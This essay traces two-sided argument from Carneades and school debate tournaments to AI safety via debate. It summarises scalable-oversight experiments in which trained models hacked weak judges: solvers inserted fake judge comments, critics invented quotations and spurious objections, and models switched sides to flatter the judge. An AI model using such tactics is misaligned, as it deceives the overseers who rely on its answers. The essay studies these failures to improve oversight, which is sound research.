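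Plato's school, the Academy, turned argument on both sides into a method in the third century BCE, under Arcesilaus. He and his successors usually let the supporters of a theory defend it and then argued against them. Their main opponents were the Stoics, who thought that a wise person could avoid all error. One of the arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) runs roughly like this:

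1. A wise person never holds a mere opinion.
2. To avoid mere opinions, a person must accept only impressions that couldn't be false.
3. No impressions are like that, because dreams and illusions can seem just as clear as true ones.
4. So a wise person accepts nothing.

The Stoics accepted the first two premises, so only the third was in dispute. Much as Nāgārjuna used only his opponents' premises, an Academic could use the argument without believing any of it and leave the Stoics to find the mistake.

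In 155 BCE Athens sent Carneades, the head of the Academy, to Rome on a diplomatic mission. According to tradition, he gave a lecture defending justice, then refuted it the next day with a lecture against justice. The early Christian writer Lactantius reports in *The Divine Institutes* that the main point of the second lecture was that people make laws for their own advantage. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades (214–129 BC)* (1998), his eloquence astounded young Romans and his arguments against justice outraged their elders. However, all the surviving accounts were written much later, and some historians doubt that he gave the lectures.

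If he did, Romans who missed the second day heard only the case for justice, while those who attended both days went home with the case against it fresh in mind.

The Stoics objected that people who are certain of nothing have no basis for action. Carneades replied that such people can act on what seems probable, and check it as carefully as the matter deserves. In his best-known example, a man in a dark room mistakes a coil of rope for a snake. He looks again, sees that it isn't moving, prods it with a stick and grows more confident that it's a rope, though he could still be wrong.

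The Roman statesman Cicero used argument on both sides of a question to find the most probable view. In his *Tusculan Disputations*, someone puts forward a thesis, such as that death is an evil, and Cicero argues against it. In *On the Nature of the Gods*, an Epicurean, a Stoic and an Academic argue at length. Cicero was an Academic himself, but he ends by saying that the Stoic's case seemed closer to the truth. So a listener who hears every side can still reach a conclusion, as long as he treats it as open to revision.

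### Communist China and the debating team

American college debaters switch sides too. In a typical tournament, a team argues for the year's policy proposal in half of the preliminary rounds and against it in the other half. The proposal for 1954–55 was that the United States should recognise the communist government of China. Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against supposed communists was losing support, and the Senate censured him in December 1954, but many people were still afraid of seeming to favour communism.

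Time reported that four state teachers colleges in Nebraska had banned the topic. One college's president said that students shouldn't "spend half their time arguing the Communist side". Other colleges complained that the arguments for recognition were nothing but Soviet propaganda, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Debating Danger* (1954). Greene and Hicks recount in *Debating Conviction* that the military academies at West Point and Annapolis also refused to take part. At least one debate director avoided the side in favour of China, fearing that people would mistake his students for communist sympathisers. But the president of the Speech Association of America refused to change the topic.

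In 1957 the speech teacher Richard Murphy argued that debate is a form of public speaking, and that a "public statement is a public commitment". He concluded that, whatever the topic, speakers shouldn't defend positions they don't believe and tournaments shouldn't require them to.

Defenders of the practice replied that a tournament is a kind of laboratory, where students try out arguments without vouching for them. The judge knows that the schedule determined who would speak for China, so the speakers don't deceive the judge about their beliefs.

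This is a good reply when the audience knows about the schedule. It's weaker when a cadet speaks in uniform, or when somebody quotes a speech the next day without mentioning the tournament. Aristotle had the same worry about answerers who defend hateful theses. An assigned side also excuses only the thesis. Everyone knows that a student who argues for recognising China may not believe the United States should do it, but if the same student makes up a trade figure, the judge will probably take it as true.

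Dennis Day went further in 1966, arguing that democracy had more to fear from people with too much conviction. He wanted to require students to argue against their own beliefs so that they would learn to state other people's convictions well. Greene and Hicks describe the result as a transfer of conviction, in which students become less attached to particular policies and more attached to debate itself as the way for a democracy to decide.

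Greene and Hicks criticise this transfer. They argue that it teaches students to distance themselves from their own beliefs, a habit that professional experts use to present their judgements as impartial. They also object that it ties debate to one liberal picture of democracy, which Americans used during the Cold War to present their country as exceptional. They don't conclude that students should argue only for what they believe. Their critics reply that switching sides weakens "us versus them" thinking and helped people resist McCarthy.

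Both accounts could be right, since a student can become more tolerant and also learn to treat a serious matter as a game. Greene and Hicks report Lawrence Grandpre's sharper version of the second worry, that debaters turn black suffering into a reason for or against a policy and use it to win. White students can even use black radical writers against black opponents. The University of Georgia's *The Project and Switch Side Debate* discusses a related objection, that a topic about slavery might force somebody to defend slavery. The reply there is that a topic can have more than two sides, so switching doesn't always mean defending the opposite of what one believes. A student might argue for one way of ending slavery and then for another.

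According to The 3NR's *Defending Switch-Sides Contest Debating*, debaters also quote Greene and Hicks's earlier work on switching sides in tournament rounds as an argument against the practice, though some of them presumably have to defend it in a later round.

Some evidence suggests that debating helps students. Beth Schueler and Katherine Larned (2023) studied policy debate in Boston's public schools by comparing the same students' test scores with and without debate. English scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher with debate, about two-thirds of what an average ninth-grader learns in a year. The gains were larger in analysis than in rote skills. But students may join a debate team just when they are becoming more serious about school, which would inflate the estimate. The study also can't separate the effect of switching sides from that of reading, coaching and practice, and it doesn't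 measure whether students became more or less honest.

### Are rules enough?

People who think good rules are enough can point to the courts. A defence lawyer may believe a client is guilty but still looks for everything that helps the client's case. The prosecutor looks for everything that hurts it, and the judge hears both.

Suppose a case has 20 relevant facts, ten on each side. A neutral investigator finds six on each side, or 12 in all. An advocate looks only for facts that help one side, but looks harder, and finds nine. Two such advocates give the judge 18 facts, although neither is trying to be fair. But if one advocate is lazy or badly paid and finds only three, the judge again learns 12 facts, but nine of them favour one side. The neutral investigator would then have served the judge better.

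The argument for rules depends on well-matched advocates and on rules that cover the ways people mislead each other. Philosophers who defend *virtue theories* of argument, such as Daniel Cohen and Andrew Aberdein, doubt that any set of rules can cover them all, and think that good argument also needs good arguers. Cohen lists four virtues: willingness to engage in argument, to listen to others, to modify one's own position and to question what seems obvious. A tournament can penalise a student for ignoring an objection, but the student may still answer it without taking it seriously.

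Aristotle suggested that philosophers and sophists choose different ways of life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars who gave up on separating the two by their methods have often returned to his suggestion.

These virtues can also be taken too far. Someone who changes position at the first objection will give up true beliefs as easily as false ones, and Cohen warns against arguers who concede too much. A judge also has trouble telling a willing listener from someone who has learned to act like one. And a bad person can give a good argument, so the judge still has to examine the argument itself. Aberdein replies that facts about an arguer sometimes affect how far people should trust an argument. That seems right when the argument depends on what the arguer saw or has left out, but much less so when the judge can check every step.

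### Is opposition the problem?

In *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (1983), Janice Moulton criticised what she called the adversary method, which assumes that the best way to evaluate a philosophical claim is to expose it to the strongest possible opposition. She argued that the method suits claims that people can state and attack one at a time, but neglects systems of ideas that they have to judge as a whole. It also encourages philosophers to mistake aggression for competence. This especially harms women, because people tend to admire aggression in men and dislike it in women.

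Trudy Govier replied in 1999 that some opposition is unavoidable. If Ana thinks the well caused the fever, she must think anyone who denies it is mistaken, and in that minimal sense they are opponents. Govier distinguished this from the insults and hostility that often accompany arguments but don't have to. Phyllis Rooney later objected to calling people opponents even in the minimal sense. If Ben gives Ana a good reason to change her mind, he has helped her, so it is odd to call him her opponent.

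Rooney is right that a disagreement between two beliefs doesn't have to become a contest between two people. But Govier's distinction doesn't answer most of Moulton's criticism. Moulton objected mainly to philosophers using the search for counterexamples above all other methods, and they can do that politely. Her argument is a reason to want other kinds of colleague alongside Resh Lakish.

### Holding one's ground

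The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer had a much lower opinion of debaters than Cohen. Around 1831 he wrote a guide to "eristical dialectic", the art of holding one's own in a dispute whether one is right or wrong. *Dialectic And Eristic* quotes his explanation of why people need it. When two people disagree, each assumes that the other is mistaken and defends what he has said even when he starts to doubt it. Schopenhauer blamed this on "the natural baseness of human nature".

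But he also saw a respectable reason for stubbornness. An objection can look decisive when it isn't, and the speaker may think of a better defence later in the dispute. *Dialectic And Eristic* adds the example of lawyers who refuse to accept that a convicted person is guilty and eventually find new evidence.

Suppose a thesis has a 50% chance of being true even after a strong objection. If it is true, its defender has a 40% chance of finding a good answer within a week. If it is false, the defender has only a 10% chance of finding something that looks like a good answer. If the defender finds an apparently good answer, the chance that the thesis is true rises to 80%. Otherwise it falls to 40%. Either way, the defender learns something by searching for a week instead of conceding at once.

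This argument supports patience but not dishonesty, because a defender can say, "I can't answer that yet, but I'm not ready to give up," without pretending that the objection is weak. Jayanta's forgetful teacher also needed time more than a trick. The argument also assumes that the defender will eventually lower his confidence if no answer comes, whereas Schopenhauer's debater never lowers his and attacks every objection whatever he thinks of it.

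### When nobody breaks a rule

Suppose Ben gives up his trick with "the cause" and sits down as soon as Ana admits that the miller's family stayed healthy. He doesn't mention the boiled water, and Ana can't, because she doesn't know about it. Every statement is true, and Ana has her chance to reply, but the council still leaves the well open.

The council could require debaters to disclose whatever they know, but it couldn't enforce this because it has no way of finding out what Ben saw through the miller's window. If Ben cared about getting the right answer, he would mention the boiled water without being asked, as al-Ghazzali thought an honest debater should.

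A study of AI models found an advantage to speaking second, a problem that debaters' virtue doesn't solve. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate moral dilemmas and other contested questions before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one format, the debaters took turns speaking, three times each, so the second always saw the first one's latest argument and had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates and alternated who went first. If the order made no difference, the second speaker should have won about 145. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more than chance could plausibly explain.

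The last speaker had an advantage even though nobody cheated and the right answer to a moral dilemma doesn't depend on who speaks last. Because the advantage comes from speaking order, making the debaters more sincere wouldn't remove it, but changing the procedure can. In the study's other format, both debaters wrote their arguments without seeing what the other was writing in that round, and the judge read them in both orders, a safeguard Carneades's Roman audience didn't have.

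### When debaters have beliefs

Carro and colleagues mainly tested whether debaters argue better for what they believe. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model 300 questions, five times each, and took its most common answer to each question as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both positions on every question.

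All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and estimate how likely one player is to beat another. In debates where the models took turns, Claude and o3 had nearly the same rating when arguing for their beliefs. Claude fell well behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs.

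A different model, GPT-5-chat, then compared single arguments without knowing what their author believed. It tended to prefer arguments that went against the author's beliefs, rating them clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though that side lost more debates. The researchers suggest that defending something one doesn't believe may take more elaborate argument, as lying does for people, but they aren't sure the comparison applies to AI.

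A simpler explanation for both results is that the believed side was often easier to defend. Many of the dilemmas had an obvious answer, such as whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications. The models seem to have agreed about many of them, and the judge probably did too. In the simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same answer to a given question about 84% of the time, regardless of which debater argued for it. Suppose both debaters and the judge believe the trainer should tell the truth, and the judge picks this answer 80% of the time whatever anyone says. The debater who argues for its own belief will then win 80% of the time, even if believing it adds nothing to its skill. The other debater would have to work harder, which could explain its more elaborate arguments.

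A better test would have two models that disagree argue for the same side. If one believes that a doctor should pay for a patient's operation and the other doesn't, both could argue for paying, against the same opponent and before the same judge. If the believer still did better after adjusting for general debating skill, that would be stronger evidence that belief itself helps.

Letting debaters choose their own side doesn't ensure sincerity either. Carro and colleagues also asked the models which side they wanted to defend, and sometimes described a judge whose character clashed with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when the researchers didn't describe the judge.

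Tournament organisers give each team both sides so that neither has an unfair advantage over the season. The study supports this precaution, whichever explanation is right, because the sides were not equal. Switching makes the contest fair to the debaters, but somebody who watches a single debate to decide whether to recognise China, or close a well, still hears one side from a person who may believe it and the other from a person who may not. If belief does make debaters more persuasive, it sways the judge towards the believer's side whether or not that side is right.

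## Does debate between AI systems help a judge find the truth?

College debaters usually argue in front of judges who can follow the subject as well as they can. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest for judges who can't. Developers train AI models partly by having people rate their answers. If an answer is too hard for the rater to assess, the model may learn to give answers that only look right. In AI debate, a second model helps the rater:

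1. Both models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so the two have no reason to deceive the judge together.

The proposal works only if lying is harder than exposing a lie. Suppose the judge asks where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first model points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that a fast passport service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the arguments that might decide the matter, not every argument about beaches and weather.

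Irving and colleagues let both models give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Many later experimenters assigned opposite answers instead, which forces one debater to argue for something false.

### Cornering a liar

In theory, a judge with modest abilities can settle enormous questions this way. Suppose a model claims that seven of the numbers from 1 to 16 are prime, when only six are. A second model challenges it:

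1. The first model has to give a count for each half. It says four from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is one too many.
2. The challenger picks the second half. The first model now says one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
3. The challenger picks 13 to 16. The first model says one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16.
4. The challenger picks 15 to 16, and the first model has to say which of the two is prime. It says 15.
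5. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and the first model loses.

The judge only had to add small numbers and check one of them. For the numbers up to a million, 20 halvings are enough.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from the theory of computation. Their judge works in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one model supplies an answer for the judge to check, as with a completed sudoku, the judge can handle the class NP. With two debaters, the judge can handle all of PSPACE, the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both players played perfectly.

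The result also assumes that the debaters play perfectly. If the challenger ever picks a half that the liar counted honestly, the lie goes undetected. A challenger who picks correctly 90% of the time would get through 20 halvings without a mistake only about 12% of the time. At 99%, the figure is about 82%. The judge also has to check the last step correctly, and human judges may side with what they already believe. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether debate works with real judges.

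### One adviser or two?

Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They often make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In consultancies with human judges, many errors happen because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

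In early experiments, how much debate helped depended on what the judge could see. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. AI judges were right 48% of the time alone, 54% with a consultant and 76% after a debate. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added subjects such as mathematics and logic, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these subjects, debate still beat consultancy but gave AI judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

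Kenton and colleagues warned that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant so often has to argue for a wrong answer, so they also tested cases where the model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. Adding a second model to argue against that answer made judges much more likely to catch a mistake, but slightly less likely to accept a correct answer.

### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debates in which neither side was forced to defend a false answer. One model, the *proposer*, solved a problem and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a *critic*, then decided whether to agree. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic.

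They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is right 60% of the time without catching a single mistake. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines precision *P*, the share of those verdicts that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the solutions deserving that verdict that get it:

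F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The judge that approves everything scores 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

Debate clearly beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The last two columns below show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, among the verdicts it got right:

| Debater and judge | Problems | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
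|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | visual puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | visual puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more.

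Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases as judges who read the whole debate.

In June the team published a rewritten post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which added mathematics, and debate now beat consultancy in five of eight comparisons. A commenter objected that a critic who may agree is closer to a grading aid than an opponent, and that macro-F1 might favour debate. The team accepted the first point and responded to the second with plain accuracy figures. These showed smaller gains for debate, of 7.6 to 10.9 points in the original three successes and 2.5 and 5.0 points in the two new ones.

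One of those new successes was weaker than it looks. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B as judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The consultant's defence had lowered the judge's score, and the critic in the debate did no more than restore it.

The updated post also casts doubt on how well the judges checked. Qwen3.5-35B had nearly always worked through the programming problems itself, yet its recall was 0.875 when the better-informed critic was right and only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems, which would account for some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critic's view.

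### People as judges

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro's team collected 507 judgments from human judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the topic.

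Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. The 507 judgments were spread over five conditions, so each of these results comes from only about a hundred people. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve, and it finished less than eight points above the 50% expected from guessing.

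AI judges gave mixed results. When the researchers didn't assign them a belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate, no better than guessing.

### Do more judges help?

When Carro's team grouped the human judges and counted their votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges produced the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%. Talking the debate over in small groups did not make people more accurate, as they were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

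For AI judges, the researchers built panels in which they told some members to believe the truth about a topic and others to believe a falsehood. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 got worse when they had to reach a consensus, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the decline came from panels in which the majority started with the true belief. These panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9% because, in some of them, the mistaken member persuaded the others.

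Accuracy rose during discussion from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven different judges, but fell slightly in panels of seven identical models. In the identical panels, judges gave up correct minority views more often than wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%). In the mixed panels, the pattern reversed (11.1% against 27.8%). The mixed judges also played people of different backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from using different models. Enlarging panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

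### The better advocate

In these experiments the researchers knew the right answers, but courts often have to decide cases on which experts disagree. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had split. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 versions of AI judges decided who should win.

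Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so each should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. But the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63% and more than 90% of cases against the weakest.

This doesn't prove the judges were wrong to follow the stronger advocate, who may have made better legal points. Advocates given a summary of the real arguments in a case beat copies of themselves that had no summary in all eight match-ups, though mostly by small margins. The effect of order would be harder to defend. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed.

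A judge that is hard to persuade isn't necessarily a good one. A version of GPT-5 nano that did almost no reasoning was the judge least influenced by the stronger advocate. But it also changed 58% of its verdicts when the order changed, and 82% when it heard an argument only for the side it had first rejected. It seems to have resisted good advocates because it couldn't tell their arguments from bad ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about a tenth of its verdicts in either test, so its verdicts seem to have depended much more on its own assessment.

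### What the judge lacks

These results are easier to reconcile if we consider what each judge lacked and whether it could check what the debaters supplied. Khan's judges lacked facts, and the debaters gave them quotes they could trust. The better judges in Elasky's experiments had all the facts but missed mistakes. A critic could point to an input on which a program failed, and the judge could check the claim by working through that input.

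The human judges in Carro's study lacked facts too, but they had no source text to check the debaters' claims against. This may be one reason why they reached only 58% accuracy when Khan's human judges reached 88%, though Khan's team had also trained its judges and kept only the best. Many of Carro's AI judges already knew the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate, and the debaters could talk them out of what they knew. In the legal cases, no fact or calculation would have settled who was right.

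The village council was in a good position by this standard. It lacked only the fact about the boiled water, which anyone could have checked with the miller. If the debaters had disagreed about whether invisible creatures in the water cause fever, the council would have heard two confident experts and had no way to choose between them.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models work together, rather than compete, to reduce their disagreement to simple points that the judge can verify. This helped the judge more than debate did when the judge was much weaker than the models.

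Irving and colleagues intended debaters to be trained on the judge's verdicts, but all these experimenters only told models how to argue. Kenton and colleagues did train debaters on verdicts in their 2026 work on reward hacking. Such training gives a debater thousands of chances to learn what a particular judge can't check.

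## Which classical rules apply to AI debate, and where do they fail?

A model trained on a judge's verdicts learns from the judge's mistakes as well as from its good decisions. If the judge favors confident answers, training produces more of them, whether or not they are right. This is called judge hacking, and it can happen without a debate. In experiments that trained a single model, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that one judge accepted 97% of a class of wrong answers that were cut off at the length limit.

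In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent helps. A solver from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. A critic, the same model with different instructions, attacked each solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. Training changed the solver and critic but not the judge, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

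Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that pretended to come from the judge or an opponent, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the solver on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small, but with a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak. That stability matters more when nobody knows the answers, because developers can't tell when to stop training.

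The critic also hacked the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, until the researchers limited each critique to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on easier problems. In that experiment the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and the hacking got worse during training.

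Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training with less computation. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. The researchers then calculated the effect of letting the solver submit whichever of several solutions the judge liked best. This lowered accuracy on programming problems, but adding a critic removed the effect. Also choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no difference.

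Kenton's preliminary runs suggest the opposite, since critics that weren't trained alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions and treated each one separately, so its method couldn't find a trick that works on every question. Long training can produce a solver that uses such a trick, and an opponent may have to keep adapting to counter it.

### A critic that defends nothing

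Kenton's critic, like the challenger in a Tibetan courtyard debate, attacks a thesis without having to defend one. This keeps the debate on whether the solver is right, which is the only question the judge has to decide.

But a Tibetan challenger argues from what the defender has granted, so nobody has to trust the challenger's own claims, as they would with an AI critic that makes assertions of its own. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The judge was easy to sway, and the critic's conduct was close to vitaṇḍā.

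The critic also sees the whole solution before it speaks, and it has the last word. With the weakened judge, letting the solver reply raised the solver's accuracy nearly to its level with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference. In Arcadia's experiments, replies helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. So a right of reply seems most useful when the judge can't check the critic's charges, though it can still do harm even then.

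### Who has to find the flaw?

The challenger in the debate about prime numbers could tell which half contained the mistake. Sometimes a challenger knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake.

Suppose a debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims is false. The challenger can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. The challenger therefore has to guess a range, with a 10% chance of being right. If the debater divides each chosen range into ten again, the chance of guessing correctly six times in a row is one in a million, so the judge will almost certainly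 see no flaw and accept the claim.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The debater may not know where the flaw is either. Taşköprüzade's rules would have let the challenger present the quick test as a counter-argument, but the judge would then have to understand the test and decide between two arguments.

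Their solution changes who has to find the mistake. In outline, *prover-estimator debate* works like this:

1. The *prover* answers the question and divides its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The *estimator* says how likely the subclaims are to be true, both separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
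4. If the prover is right about the direction, it gains the size of the error. If it is wrong, it loses that amount.
5. They continue with the chosen subclaim until they reach something a human can check.

In the example, the estimator can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, but that exactly one of the ten claims is false. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a human can check whichever range the prover picks. The prover picks at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten it gains 0.1, and otherwise it loses 0.9. On average it gains

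0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying "too high", because it can't find the flaw. If all ten claims were true and the prover could establish any of them, it could gain 0.1 every time by picking one and saying "too low".

The estimator's doubts resemble objections in Islamic disputation, and they avoid usurpation because the estimator never tries to prove a subclaim false. But a human challenger could doubt everything without penalty, while the estimator has to specify how much it doubts each subclaim and is penalized if its doubts are too large.

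The drawback is that some sound arguments fail. An argument that needs all ten steps to be true fails if the estimator doubts each step by only 10%, and the prover gains little by exposing such small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities. Suppose that 20 of 30 studies find that a drug works. Most of the studies would still support the drug if four of the 20 were wrong. To cast doubt on that majority, the estimator would have to expect about five to be wrong, which means doubting each by 25%. The prover can exploit an error that large. If an argument isn't stable, the protocol errs on the side of rejecting it.

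The guarantee is a theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability. Under the theorem, the estimator's work can grow with 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so the prover should offer only a few at a time.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play this game on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly below zero. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou conclude that training may not produce the behaviour that the theory rewards, though they don't think they have refuted the theory. Their models were very small, with one to eight billion parameters, and struggled even to divide a claim sensibly.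 They also didn't test the protocol's main promise, which concerns obfuscated arguments.

### Penalties that a program can apply

The limit on critiques is the closest thing in Kenton's experiment to a point of defeat. A critic that goes over the limit loses reward in proportion to the excess. Anybody can recognise this fault without understanding the argument, just as they can recognise when a debater falls silent in a Nyāya debate.

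The penalty worked, and runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy. But a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. The limit made rhetorical tactics less effective but didn't stop them. The critic still used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject a solution for what it called a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

Gautama also penalised debaters who left out part of an argument or put its parts in the wrong order. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar without a critic, making the solver write short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than it did without the rule and later fell faster. The researchers suspect that keeping to the format took effort away from the mathematics.

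Other faults seem better suited to automatic penalties. A program could reject unfinished answers and check whether a critic's quotations appear in the solution, much as Khan's program marked genuine quotations from a story. A critic's invented mathematical error is harder to penalise because, as with Dharmakīrti's rule against false allegations, the judge has to understand the proof.

### Permission to agree

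A person in a vāda could give up a thesis without disgrace, and al-Ghazzali's ideal debater didn't mind who found the truth. Elasky and colleagues gave their AI critic similar freedom by letting it agree with a solution, but they didn't train it on the verdicts, so it had no chance to learn that agreeing loses points.

In most runs, the researchers told Kenton's critic to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and to confirm any correct solution. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic told to attack.

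A critic can get more reward by quibbling with a correct solution than by agreeing with it. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions when the critic agrees with them and 85% when it quibbles. The critic's average reward is then 0.05 for agreeing and 0.15 for quibbling. Because quibbling triples the reward, training would favor it even if the critic were instructed to be honest. Allowing draws didn't solve the problem either, since preliminary runs with draws did no better than training without a critic.

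The obvious alternative is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The researchers tried this using the true answers, and the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task, so convincing this judge was harder than identifying right solutions. In any case, developers who had the true answers could train the solver on them directly.

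### How much does the judge have to read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculate how little of a debate a judge needs to see. They call the two roles in one of their proofs "defender" and "challenger", and another of their methods *cross-examination*. One debater writes down every step of a calculation, and the other accepts it or points to a single wrong step. Suppose each step combines two earlier yes-or-no values into a new one. In a calculation with about a million steps, the judge needs 23 bits, however complex the rest of the calculation is: 20 to find the disputed step, one to read its result and two to read the values that went into it.

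A judge who checks one step at a time is in much the same position as onlookers at a Tibetan debate. But like the earlier PSPACE result, this result assumes perfect debaters and an accurate judge. Checking one step at a time also wouldn't expose an omission like Ben's silence about the boiled water.

A judge who is nearly always right may not be good enough. If a judge consistently gets one step in 10,000 wrong, they would wrongly reject about 100 steps in a correct calculation with a million steps, and a dishonest challenger needs to find only one of them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes these errors from random noise. Asking the judge again can correct random errors but not consistent ones.

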